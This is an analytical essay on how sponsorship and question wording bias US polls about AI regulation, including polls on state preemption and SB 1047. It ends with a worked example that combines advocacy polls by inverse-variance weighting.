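The earlier polls were about the ten-year moratorium. In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,022 voters, 59% opposed putting it in the budget bill. The same survey asked voters to agree or disagree that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", and 81% agreed. Among Republicans, 50% opposed the provision and 78% agreed with the statement. Agreement bias and the loaded phrasing probably explain some of the difference. Pro-caution groups therefore use the same technique as TechNet, and the plain question is the one to record.

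The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* printed its June question in full, with all the answer options. The poll asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation in Congress to block states from regulating AI for ten years. Of these, 18% supported it, 55% opposed it and 27% were unsure, for net support of −37. The November question dropped the ten-year limit and mentioned the military bill, and net support was −38. Either mentioning military spending made little difference, or it reduced support about as much as the ten-year limit had.

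YouGov, which did the interviewing for both of those polls, also ran its own poll on preemption. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) surveyed 14,928 adults on 26 November. The percentages appear without labels, but read in the order YouGov used for the same question a few months later, they show 34% in support, 36% opposed and 30% unsure, or net support of −2. Less than a week earlier, the institute had published net support of −38 from a poll YouGov conducted.

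The institute interviewed voters, while YouGov interviewed all adults, and the institute's question named Congress and the military bill. Neither difference obviously explains the 36-point gap. The earlier questions in the institute's survey might, but it hasn't published them. YouGov (2026) repeated the question in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and found 31% in support and 40% opposed. Net support fell 7 points, a little more than sampling error would normally produce. But in the spring survey the question came directly after one in which 75% wanted more regulation of AI, so the question order may explain part of the change.

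Polls that ask who should be in charge give a different picture. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December Fox News poll with more options, in which the technology industry came first. Common Sense Media's poll seems to contradict Annenberg's. According to Public Citizen, it found that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, while Annenberg found a lead of more than three to one for the federal government. Someone could trust the states more and still want the federal government to lead, but both margins are hard to believe together. The preemption section of Public Citizen's poll collection includes the Common Sense Media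 and Institute for Family Studies polls but not TechNet's.

In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project ran a poll that included a reason in each answer, either that states could "address local needs" or that companies could avoid "a patchwork of regulations". Both reasons are fair, but one serves residents and the other companies, and the question began by mentioning Trump's order. The institute's January 2026 survey, with a different polling firm, found that 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Toscano and Stone say that they tried to word every question neutrally, and they cite respondents who complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who hate AI may think even a balanced question favours it.

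In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project polled the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the two members of Congress behind a new preemption bill. Its release, *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), reports majorities against "weakening" state laws on catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan would probably not accept "weaken" as a description of their bill, and the release gives no figure for support.

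| Date | Sponsor | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Common Sense Media | Ten-year block in the budget bill | 59% oppose |
| June 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | Ten-year block by Congress | 18% support, 55% oppose |
| November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | Block in a military spending bill | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| November 2025 | TechNet | One national policy or 50 state ones | 71% national, 29% states |
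| November 2025 | Demand Progress | Whether states may make AI laws | 35% no, 52% yes |
| November 2025 | YouGov, for itself | Federal government blocking state laws | 34% support, 36% oppose |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| December 2025 | Tech Oversight Project | Whether states may pass AI laws | 24% no, 57% yes |
| January 2026 | Institute for Family Studies | Whether states should be free to regulate AI use | 62% yes |
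| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Who should lead on regulating AI | Federal 52%, states 15% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov, for itself | Federal government blocking state laws | 31% support, 40% oppose |
| May 2026 | Tech Oversight Project | Weakening state laws on catastrophic risk, in two districts | 56% and 63% oppose |

In the polls that asked about stopping states from legislating and give figures for both sides, more people opposed the idea than supported it, by margins ranging from 2 points in YouGov's own November poll to 38 points in the institute's. Polls about who should lead belong in a separate average, because the federal government can lead while states still pass laws. TechNet's 71% belongs in that second group and shouldn't count as support for preemption.

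For each new proposal, forecasters also have to check how well the polls match the bill. A bill that only blocks state laws is closest to YouGov's question. A bill that sets federal standards and stops states from exceeding them is closer to Demand Progress's question, which offered a choice between a floor and a ceiling. No other sponsor has asked about that choice, and only two-thirds of Demand Progress's sample reached the question.

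## Comparing advocacy polls with polls that have no stake

Polls by pro-caution groups lean fairly little on general questions, such as whether AI worries people or whether government should regulate it. Their figures are above those of benchmark polls about as often as below. The wide gaps on SB 1047 and preemption came from questions about specific proposals. Industry groups have published too few general questions for anyone to measure their lean the same way.

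### How to match questions

A forecaster can estimate a sponsor's lean by finding the benchmark poll question closest to one of the sponsor's, then subtracting the benchmark's percentage for the answer the sponsor favours from the sponsor's percentage. The two questions should match on subject, answer options, population and date, because a mismatch on any of these can shift the result by more than most sponsors' lean does.

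Differences in answer options are the biggest obstacle to comparing these polls. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% thought it was. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), whose interviews overlapped with Quinnipiac's by two days, reported 65% for "too little", 26% for "about the right amount" and 8% for "too much". If Annenberg's last two answers are combined as "doing enough", its margin is 31 points and Quinnipiac's is 61, a 30-point gap between two pollsters with no stake.

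The choice of population to poll matters less. Many advocacy polls interview likely voters, who are older on average than adults in general. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. If a likely-voter sample had 10 points more people from the oldest group and 10 points fewer from the youngest, that alone would raise the share who are more concerned than excited by about 3 points.

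How much a poll's date matters depends on the question. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, so two polls taken six months apart could differ by 8 points without any sponsor effect. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share who feel more concerned than excited has been between 50% and 52% in every survey since 2023.

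Matching the subject takes the most judgement. In Fox News (2026), a May poll of registered voters, 80% wanted AI regulation to prioritise protecting public interests and 19% promoting innovation. Fox has no declared position on AI rules, but its question still favours one answer because few people will choose against "public interests". It is a poor benchmark for any particular law.

### Who paid for the benchmark polls

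The Associated Press and NORC fund their joint polls themselves (AP-NORC 2026, topline). Annenberg hires the research company SSRS to do its interviewing. Gallup ran its survey on AI and business with Bentley University (Gallup 2026). Fox News has a Democratic firm and a Republican firm direct its polls together, including its January poll (Fox News 2026). YouGov (2026) reports polls it carried out with The Economist, and CBS News (2026) is the news organisation's own poll. News outlets may prefer striking results, but these don't campaign on AI rules.

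When a poll first appears in a news outlet, it is worth checking who paid for it, because the outlet may not have. In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) first reported a survey of 1,502 registered voters on the news site Semafor. The client was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Anyone who records this as a Semafor poll will count an advocacy poll as a benchmark.

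The same thing can happen with AIPI's polls. Public Citizen's April 2026 memo lists five of them, and the links for four lead to The Hill, TIME, Politico and the newsletter Transformer. Public Citizen also attributes a survey of parents to the polling firm Echelon Insights alone, although the link leads to the National Parents Union, an advocacy group.

Two more polls measured whether Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives AP-NORC's results from September, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full set of answers.

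| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Fox News | 1,005 registered voters | Whether AI use is moving too fast | 60% too fast |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | Adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace, 16% not sure |
| 17 February–20 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% right amount |
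| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | Whether government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% no, 13% yes |
| 4–11 May | Gallup with Bentley University | 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm than good | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| 13–15 May | CBS News | 2,064 adults | Whether AI will increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs | 65% decrease, 18% increase, 17% no effect |
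| 15–18 May | Fox News | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | Americans | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 65% too quickly, 1% too slowly, 22% right pace |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults | Same as in the spring | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% right amount |
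| 22–28 June | Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

### How far the benchmarks disagree

A sponsor effect has to be larger than the ordinary differences between polls with no stake to be detectable. The question about pace is best for measuring those differences because four organisations asked it in similar words in 2026. The table has four results, and YouGov also got 71% on a similar question three weeks before it got 65%. The five figures range from 60% to 71%, average 64.6% and have a standard deviation of 4 points. In polls the size of AP-NORC's, sampling error should produce a standard deviation of only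 about 1.5 points, so the rest comes from differences in wording, timing and panels.

If a sponsor with no lean asked the same question, its result would typically differ from that average by 4 × √(1 + 1/5), or 4.4 points. A single advocacy poll result therefore has to be about 9 points from the average before ordinary variation becomes a poor explanation. Five polls give only a rough estimate of the spread, and allowing for that raises the threshold to about 12 points.

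Close agreement between headline figures can also mislead. Pew Research Center's and AP-NORC's polls are 1 point apart on "too fast", but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure and almost none of AP-NORC's were. Among people who gave a view, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. It's worth checking how a pollster counts undecided respondents before dropping them. Pew Research Center (2026) explains that if a question doesn't offer "not sure", telephone respondents who say they don't know go into "no answer" along with people who refused.

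Middle answers widen the gaps further. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. In Gallup's poll, 39% thought AI does more harm than good, and more than half chose "equal". Quinnipiac, which asked about people's own daily lives, found that 55% expected more harm than good and 11% offered no opinion, and it reported no middle answer.

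The pattern was the same for data centres. In overlapping surveys, Quinnipiac University found that 65% opposed one in their community, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which let people answer "neither", found that 49% opposed one in their area. The 9 to 12 points from the question about pace are therefore a minimum threshold, which should be higher for questions with different answer options.

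### Wording tests since 2023

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI research. Across three versions of the question, 58% to 61% supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it. In an early test of different wording, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then put a more neutral version to 2,444 adults on the online platform Prolific. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned over 1,000 technology leaders signing an open letter for a pause. The new version mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

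Rethink Priorities suggested that its neutral wording might explain the lower support, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing statement and still found 60% to 21%. The polls also differed in sample and weighting. The comparison wasn't a clean test of sponsorship either, since YouGov had no stake and Rethink Priorities hoped its findings might inform advocacy on AI risk.

The same survey produced larger gaps in other directions. It found 70% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% against. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked a very similar question and found 55% in favour and 41% against. The difference in net support was 35 points, this time in favour of regulation. Rethink Priorities also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm, while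 Monmouth found 9% and 41%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have alarmed people. It had also offered fewer answers, and 46% chose the middle one.

The most useful newer test is a June 2026 survey by an advocacy sponsor, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, five as a choice between two policies and three as support-or-oppose questions. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. AIPI put the 78% near the top of its report. The midpoint of the range is 68.5%, almost the same as the 68% who told Annenberg that summer that government had done too little. The questions are too different for the match to prove much, but it suggests that AIPI's headline figure was about 10 points higher than the support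 its typical wording produced.

AIPI also tested support for banning a local data centre. It found that 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a centre built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. The description of the ban was the same both times, so the 19-point fall came from the change in the alternative. Randomised tests comparing an advocate's question with a neutral one are still hard to find for AI policy.

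### The lean in each camp

The table pairs each of seven items from pro-caution groups with its closest benchmark. The last column is the advocacy figure minus the benchmark figure, so a positive number favours the sponsor. The figures for the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) come from a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette.

| Subject | Pro-caution poll | Benchmark poll | Difference |
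|---|---|---|---|
| Government rules | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 78% prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: 68% say government has done too little | +10 |
| Concern | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 56% more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2026: 52% | +4 |
| Human control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 84% want Congress to address the risk of losing control | AP-NORC, September 2026: about 80% call keeping AI under human control very or extremely important | +4 |
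| Jobs | Tech Oversight Project, December 2025: 69% agree AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University, March 2026: 70% expect a decrease | −1 |
| Local data centres | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 57% would ban one built under no AI rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: 61% oppose one in their area | −4 |
| Speed of development | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025: 73% want it slow and heavily regulated | Fox News, December 2025: 80% want it careful | −7 |
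| Too fast | Alex Bores's organisation, September 2026: about 50% | AP-NORC, September 2026: 64% | −14 |

The average difference is −1 point, with a 95% margin of about 7 points, so there is no detectable lean in the share choosing the cautious answer. Several pairs are only loosely matched. A ban is a stronger demand than opposition, and Gold's article gives only the "too fast" figure from Bores's poll. The gap on government rules is the only large one in the sponsors' favour. It exceeds the combined sampling margin of about 5.5 points but is within the normal range of disagreement between benchmarks.

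The results differ slightly on net support, which can be calculated for the four pairs that give figures for both sides. On this measure, the pro-caution polls lean by +10 on rules, +8 on speed, +5 on jobs and −5 on concern. The average of +4.5 is close to the 4 points found in election polls, but with only four pairs its margin of error is about 11 points. The lean can also change considerably with the benchmark. Measured against CBS News, the lean on jobs is 20 points, because a third of CBS's respondents expected either more jobs or no effect.

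The lean is small because most Americans already want more regulation of AI, so almost any fair question gives a pro-caution group a result it can publish. Sponsors gain more from favourable wording on a particular bill, where opinion is less settled, and the lean on those questions varies widely. AIPI's polls on SB 1047 were within a few points of the universities' poll, while the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov differed by 36 points on preemption.

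Advocacy polls may still mislead about how much the parties differ. AIPI calls partisan differences negligible and reports gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little, and in AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. AIPI's sample doesn't explain the difference, since its 9-point party gap on concern versus excitement is close to the 7 points Roser reports from Pew. More likely, people don't think of politicians when asked about an off switch, but they judge a Republican president when asked what the government has done. Votes on a real bill will probably split more like answers to the second kind of question.

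On the industry side, three comparisons are possible, and they point in different directions. The Bold Decision poll on SB 1047 was 55 to 60 points less favourable to the bill than the benchmarks with similar questions. TechNet's 71% for one national policy was, if anything, below Annenberg's 78% for federal leadership among people who picked a level of government. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, found that 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, according to Public Citizen, while Quinnipiac found 36% in favour of the military using AI to select targets. These results are too different for an average to be meaningful, so anyone who needs a number for industry lean has to assume one and allow a wide margin around it.

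### Poll compilations

A compilation adds a second stage of selection, which can mislead even if every poll in it is neutral. The five "too fast" results range from 60% to 71%, so a compiler who quotes only one of them could report either figure.

Sometimes a pro-caution group and an industry group could each quote the same poll accurately and give opposite impressions. In its late-May poll, for example, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with five statements about AI, without naming the speakers. Majorities agreed with four, including Pope Leo's view that AI cannot know what love or responsibility mean (83%) and the Google chief executive's prediction that AI will open up ways of doing things we can't yet imagine (65%).

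Public Citizen's memo has 24 entries, and by my count about half come from groups that campaign on technology, children's safety or related causes.

Public Citizen's list of polls includes the May 2025 Common Sense Media survey twice. Public Citizen says its findings hold across dozens of polls over the past decade, but the oldest poll on the list dates from December 2021. It also says voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, which goes further than its evidence. In the Future of Life Institute survey it cites, only 17% thought expert-level AI should never be developed.

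The omissions mostly favour Public Citizen's side. Besides TechNet's poll, the memo leaves out Bold Decision's poll and YouGov's almost even result on blocking state laws. It cites the 70% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll who expect fewer jobs, but not the near-even split on whether AI will do more harm or good in health care (45% to 43%). But it also leaves out a figure that would have helped its case, citing the 69% who wanted more regulation in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll instead of the 74% in the newer one.

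Roser's comparison is more reliable because it has a stated rule for which surveys to include. It uses only surveys that picked people at random and published their full wording and results, which excludes AIPI's and YouGov's opt-in panels. To show why random selection matters, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a random panel and found 3%.

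All five surveys that met the rule had more negative than positive answers. Roser had to choose one question from each, and Annenberg's question on medical research would have given the opposite result, with 57% expecting a positive impact and 16% a negative one. A question about AI's effect on the whole country is fairer for a general comparison.

Even a careful compilation can misinterpret a poll. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and Roser concludes that most Americans believe this risk exists. YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, after 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. Neither question supports such a general conclusion. Rethink Priorities noted in 2023 that people asked how concerned they are may be reporting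 how likely they think something is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel.

A review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is more cautious than either compilation. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) describe American and British opinion as mixed, perhaps leaning towards concern, and warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Part of the difference from Roser probably reflects a real change in opinion, since the share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026.

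Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their review is not systematic. They also draw on AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. It is better suited to the problem, because a forecaster could pull every question on a subject from it, whatever the answers were. But it covers only 2014 to 2023, so it has none of the polls on SB 1047 or preemption. For newer polls, the nearest substitute is to search the benchmark pollsters' sites for every question on the subject and write down the results before opening a campaign's memo.

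## Correcting a set of AI polls: a worked example

Once a forecaster has several polls on the same bill, the remaining job is to turn them into one number with a realistic range around it. Seven steps will do that:

1. Get the topline of each poll, or set the poll aside.
2. Write down the quantity to estimate, including whose opinion it is and what those people have read about the bill.
3. Group the polls by sponsor and average within each group.
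4. Shift a group's result only if a matched benchmark question shows a lean.
5. Add an allowance for wording error to each group's uncertainty.
6. Combine the groups, giving less weight to the less certain ones.
7. Change the assumptions one at a time and see how far the answer moves.

SB 1047 is a hard case because its polls disagree so widely. But a supporter and a critic of the bill wrote one of the polls together, and few other bills have a poll like that.

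### Which polls go in

Ballotpedia applies a version of step 1. It covers an election poll only if the poll discloses its questions, results, method and margin of error, and it requires pollsters who use opt-in samples to weight their results.

Three of the nine polls on SB 1047 drop out because their published accounts give no figure for opposition: David Binder Research's May poll, AIPI's late-August poll and the Latino Community Foundation's poll. The three universities' poll also drops out, because USC Today paraphrases its question instead of quoting it. The poll's result, 56.9% to 14.7%, plays no part in the calculation, so it can serve as a check at the end.

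For step 2, a reasonable target is net support among California voters in the summer of 2024, after they read a short, accurate description of the bill and the main argument on each side. That rules out the poll YouGov ran for Economic Security Project Action, which interviewed voters nationwide and gave them no opposing argument.

Four polls are left. AIPI's July and early-August polls gave net support of +39 and +40, Bold Decision's gave −18, and the joint poll by AIPI's director and Dean Ball gave +37 on its first question. Rosenblatt's memo on the Bold Decision poll prints the questions but doesn't mention weighting or how the firm recruited its online sample, so a strict reader of Ballotpedia's rule might drop that poll too.

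### Three simple averages

The plain average of the four polls is +24.5. AIPI gets half the weight in that average only because it polled twice.

Counting each sponsor once removes that advantage. AIPI's two polls average +39.5, and averaging that with the other two groups, −18 and +37, gives +19.5. AIPI also ran and published the joint poll, but it counts as a separate group because Ball agreed to its wording, and differences in wording explain the gaps between these results.

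An analyst could next correct each camp by the 3 points that Silver Bulletin finds in presidential polls with partisan sponsors. AIPI's average becomes +36.5 and Bold Decision's result becomes −15, but the mean is still +19.5. The two shifts cancel, as they will whenever an analyst moves two opposing groups by the same amount and weights them equally.

These polls don't support a 3-point shift anyway. AIPI's average is 2.5 points above the joint poll and about 3 below the universities' poll, so it has no clear lean to remove. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll by Bold Decision is 55 points below the joint poll, and a 3-point shift would barely narrow that gap.

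Shifting the Chamber's result by the full 55 points would turn −18 into +37, which is the joint poll's result, so the joint poll would count twice. If the only matched benchmark is already in the set, a forecaster should leave the sponsor's number unadjusted and treat it as very uncertain.

Two education polls from rival sponsors show why the uncertainty should be assigned to the wording and not to the sample. Education Next's *Why Do Two Good Polls Get Different Results?* compares the journal's own survey with one by PDK, an educators' association. On questions with the same wording, the two surveys came within 2 points of each other. For instance, 23% and 21% gave the nation's schools an A or a B. The results differed on several topics where the questions differed.

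### Adding an error for wording

Suppose each camp's question could be off by 25 points of net support and the jointly written question by 10. These are assumptions, and they are standard errors, so a camp's result could easily be 40 points out. Step 6 then weights each group by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error:

estimate = Σ(xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

standard error = 1 / √Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

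Here xᵢ is a group's net support and σᵢ its error. A group with twice the error of another gets a quarter of the weight. For the three groups, the sum is

(39.5/625 − 18/625 + 37/100) / (1/625 + 1/625 + 1/100) = 30.6

with a standard error of 8.7. The corrected figure is therefore about +31, give or take 9, and a 95% range runs from about +14 to +48. The joint poll has 76% of the weight, and each camp has 12%.

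The joint poll gets more weight than both camps' polls combined as long as its error is below 25/√2, or about 18 points. On these assumptions, one question that a supporter and a critic agreed on is as informative as polls from six advocacy sponsors whose errors are independent.

The standard error from sampling is about 3 points for each of the three groups. Adding its square to the variances only lowers the estimate from 30.6 to 30.3, so collecting more interviews would do little to improve this average.

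### Where the 25 and the 10 could come from

G. Elliott Morris's *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of wording errors. Morris asked 1,035 adults differently worded versions of the same policy question in one survey, separated by unrelated items. On "amnesty" for people who had entered the country illegally, 45% were in favour and 47% against. On a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, 76% were in favour and 18% against. Net support differed by 60 points between the two versions. Across immigration, the budget and transgender rights, wording changed net support by 20 to 60 points.

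If two questions have independent errors of size σ, the gap between them will typically be about σ√2. Gaps of 20 to 60 points imply errors of about 14 to 42 points each, a range that includes 25. But the two immigration questions describe somewhat different policies, and Morris chose contrasts he expected to be striking, so his test probably overstates the typical error, although campaign groups also look for striking wording.

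A forecaster can also use the AI polls that can be compared with a fairly similar poll. Three of these comparisons cover specific proposals: AIPI differs from the joint poll by 2.5 points, the Chamber differs from the joint poll by 55, and the Institute for Family Studies differs from YouGov on preemption by 36. The root mean square of these gaps is 38 points, well above 25. Three cases are very few, and the true figure is likely to be lower because two of them were noticed for how much they disagreed.

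The joint poll's own three questions are the best evidence of its error. Net support on them was +37, +26 and +15, a standard deviation of 11. Some of that spread comes from giving respondents more arguments and endorsements, so it doesn't reflect wording error alone, but it makes 10 a sensible starting value.

Using the spread within a sponsor's own poll would be a mistake, because it can't reveal a lean that runs through the whole questionnaire. In July, AIPI also asked whether state legislators should vote for SB 1047, and 47% said they should and 15% said they shouldn't, a margin of +32. The margin was +39 when AIPI asked about support and +41 when it asked which side had the better arguments. These three results have a standard deviation of only about 5 points, but the Chamber's result is 50 points below the lowest of them.

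Experiments would give much better estimates. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes one that YouGov ran on a different subject in February 2026. Half the respondents read about a government website offering discounts on prescription drugs, and 57% approved. The other half read the same description with the site's name, TrumpRx.gov, added, and 41% approved.

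A pollster could measure a camp's error in the same way by asking a random half of a sample the camp's exact question and the other half a jointly written one, then repeating this for several bills. The typical gap between the halves, after removing the part due to sampling, would replace the figure of 25. Ten bills would be enough to estimate it to within roughly a fifth of its value.

### Changing the assumptions

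The table changes one thing at a time from the main calculation.

| Change | Net support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None: 25 for each camp, 10 for the joint poll | +31 | 9 |
| Joint poll's error is 5 | +35 | 5 |
| Joint poll's error is 15 | +26 | 11 |
| Each camp's error is 40 | +34 | 9 |
| Add Economic Security Project Action's national poll (+66), with an error of 25 | +34 | 8 |
| Leave out Bold Decision | +37 | 9 |
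| Leave out AIPI's own polls | +29 | 9 |
| Use the joint poll's second question (+26) | +22 | 9 |
| Use the joint poll's last question (+15) | +14 | 9 |
| Leave out the joint poll | +11 | 18 |

Changing the assumed errors moves the estimate by at most 5 points, while choosing a different question from the joint poll moves it by up to 17. The decision in step 2 about what respondents should have read therefore matters more than any of the statistics that follow. A forecaster interested in opinion after a noisy public fight should use the last question as the target, which gives an estimate near +14.

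Without the joint poll, the estimate is the midpoint between AIPI and the Chamber, and the 95% range runs from about −24 to +45. Most AI bills have no joint poll, because nobody has persuaded both sides to write a question together. For those bills, an estimate based on advocacy polls alone may be no more precise than "somewhere between clear opposition and strong support".

The calculation also assumes that the groups' errors are independent, which is doubtful for AIPI and the joint poll because AIPI ran both with online panels. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, AIPI's own polls would get no weight and the estimate would be +29, the same as if they were left out. So this assumption matters less than it might seem.

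The assumed errors may also be too small to explain the disagreement. Bold Decision's result is 49 points below the combined estimate, almost twice its assumed error. A common remedy is to compare each group's distance from the estimate with its assumed error and widen the final range if the distances are too large. Here that raises the standard error from 9 to about 13, and I would use 13 in a forecast.

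The calculation left out the universities' poll, which had net support at +42. That is nearly 12 points above the corrected estimate, a gap that would not be unusual if the universities' question also had a wording error of 10 points. It is 18 points above the plain average and 23 above the average that counts each sponsor once.

Counting each sponsor once made the average less accurate by this check, because it reduced the weight of AIPI's polls, which happened to be close to the neutral result. The rule keeps a sponsor from dominating the average by publishing many polls, but it doesn't account for which sponsor's polls are more accurate.

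### Ten more polls from one side

Supporters of SB 1047 repeatedly published polls, and Economic Security Project Action used one to back up another. The table shows how the four-poll average would change if AIPI published ten more polls at its usual +39.5, or if the Chamber published ten more at −18.

| Method | Four polls | Ten more from AIPI | Ten more from the Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +24.5 | +35.2 | −5.9 |
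| 538's square-root rule | +24.5 | +30.0 | +8.9 |
| Each sponsor once | +19.5 | +19.5 | +19.5 |
| Inverse variance, with sampling error | +30.3 | +30.4 | +30.3 |

Adding ten polls from the Chamber would turn the bill's 24-point lead into a 6-point deficit, even if no voter changed their mind. Adding ten from AIPI instead would produce a figure that seems to show a broad consensus across 14 polls, although 13 of them would come from AIPI.

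The 538 rule comes from its 2025 approval average. As Morris explains, when a pollster published n polls within 14 days, each got a weight of √(1/n), so eleven polls counted as about 3.3. The figures in the table are based only on that rule and on the assumption that the new polls came out within two weeks of the sponsor's August poll. The rule reduces the effect of flooding but doesn't remove it. Because it applies to each polling firm rather than each sponsor, a sponsor could avoid it by spreading its ten polls over ten firms.

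Decision Desk HQ's *Polling Methodology* describes a stricter rule for election campaign polls. A candidate's first internal poll enters the average as usual, and any later ones go into that same entry, so each sponsor effectively counts once. But Decision Desk HQ defines an internal poll as one commissioned by a candidate or campaign committee, so the rule wouldn't cover polls commissioned by a think tank or trade association.

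Adding polls from the same sponsor hardly moves the inverse-variance estimate because it assumes that all of them share the same 25-point wording error. More polls reduce only the sampling error, which was already tiny. This assumption discounts the extra polls slightly too much if a sponsor rewrites its question each time. But if 20 points of the error are common to all of AIPI's polls and another 15 vary from poll to poll (the squares add, so the total is still 25), ten more polls raise the estimate by only 0.3 points.

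A poll adds information when it has a new sponsor, comes from a benchmark pollster, or uses wording that the other side helped write. A forecaster who sees a headline about one group's fifth poll should check whether the question is new and, if it isn't, can mostly ignore the poll.

### Leaving out every advocacy poll

Roser's comparison is a case where excluding advocacy polls works. His five surveys all point the same way, so he can set them side by side without correcting them or combining them into one number. For general attitudes to AI, this is simpler and safer than correcting advocacy polls.

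Excluding advocacy-sponsored polls usually leaves almost nothing on a particular bill. For SB 1047 it would leave only the universities' poll, with its +42 result, and Roser's further demand for published wording would remove that too. For the November 2025 preemption fight it would leave YouGov's own question, which found net support of −2 that month and −9 the following spring. A forecaster who has one well-worded benchmark poll on the exact proposal should probably use it instead of correcting the advocacy polls. The advocacy toplines are still worth reading in that case, because they show which arguments move people and by how much.

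### Averaging everything unadjusted

Decision Desk HQ's objection to subjective adjustments applies to the worked example, since the errors of 25 and 10 are judgements. But an unadjusted average also involves a judgement, because it treats the Chamber's question and the joint question as equally good measures of opinion. With the inverse-variance method, a critic can at least see the assumed errors and change them.

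That assumption is tolerable for elections, where the questions are nearly identical, but not for an AI bill.

### Using only trends

A forecaster who only wants to know whether opinion is moving can ignore a sponsor's lean if it stays the same. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels when one poll is subtracted from another.

*The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson 2017) describes a well-tested way of building on this, which political scientists have used since 1988 to track how liberal or conservative Americans are on policy. Pollsters keep changing their questions, so most questions are not asked in most years. Stimson's American series for 1952 to 2016 uses 154 questions, with answers for only about a third of the possible question-year combinations.

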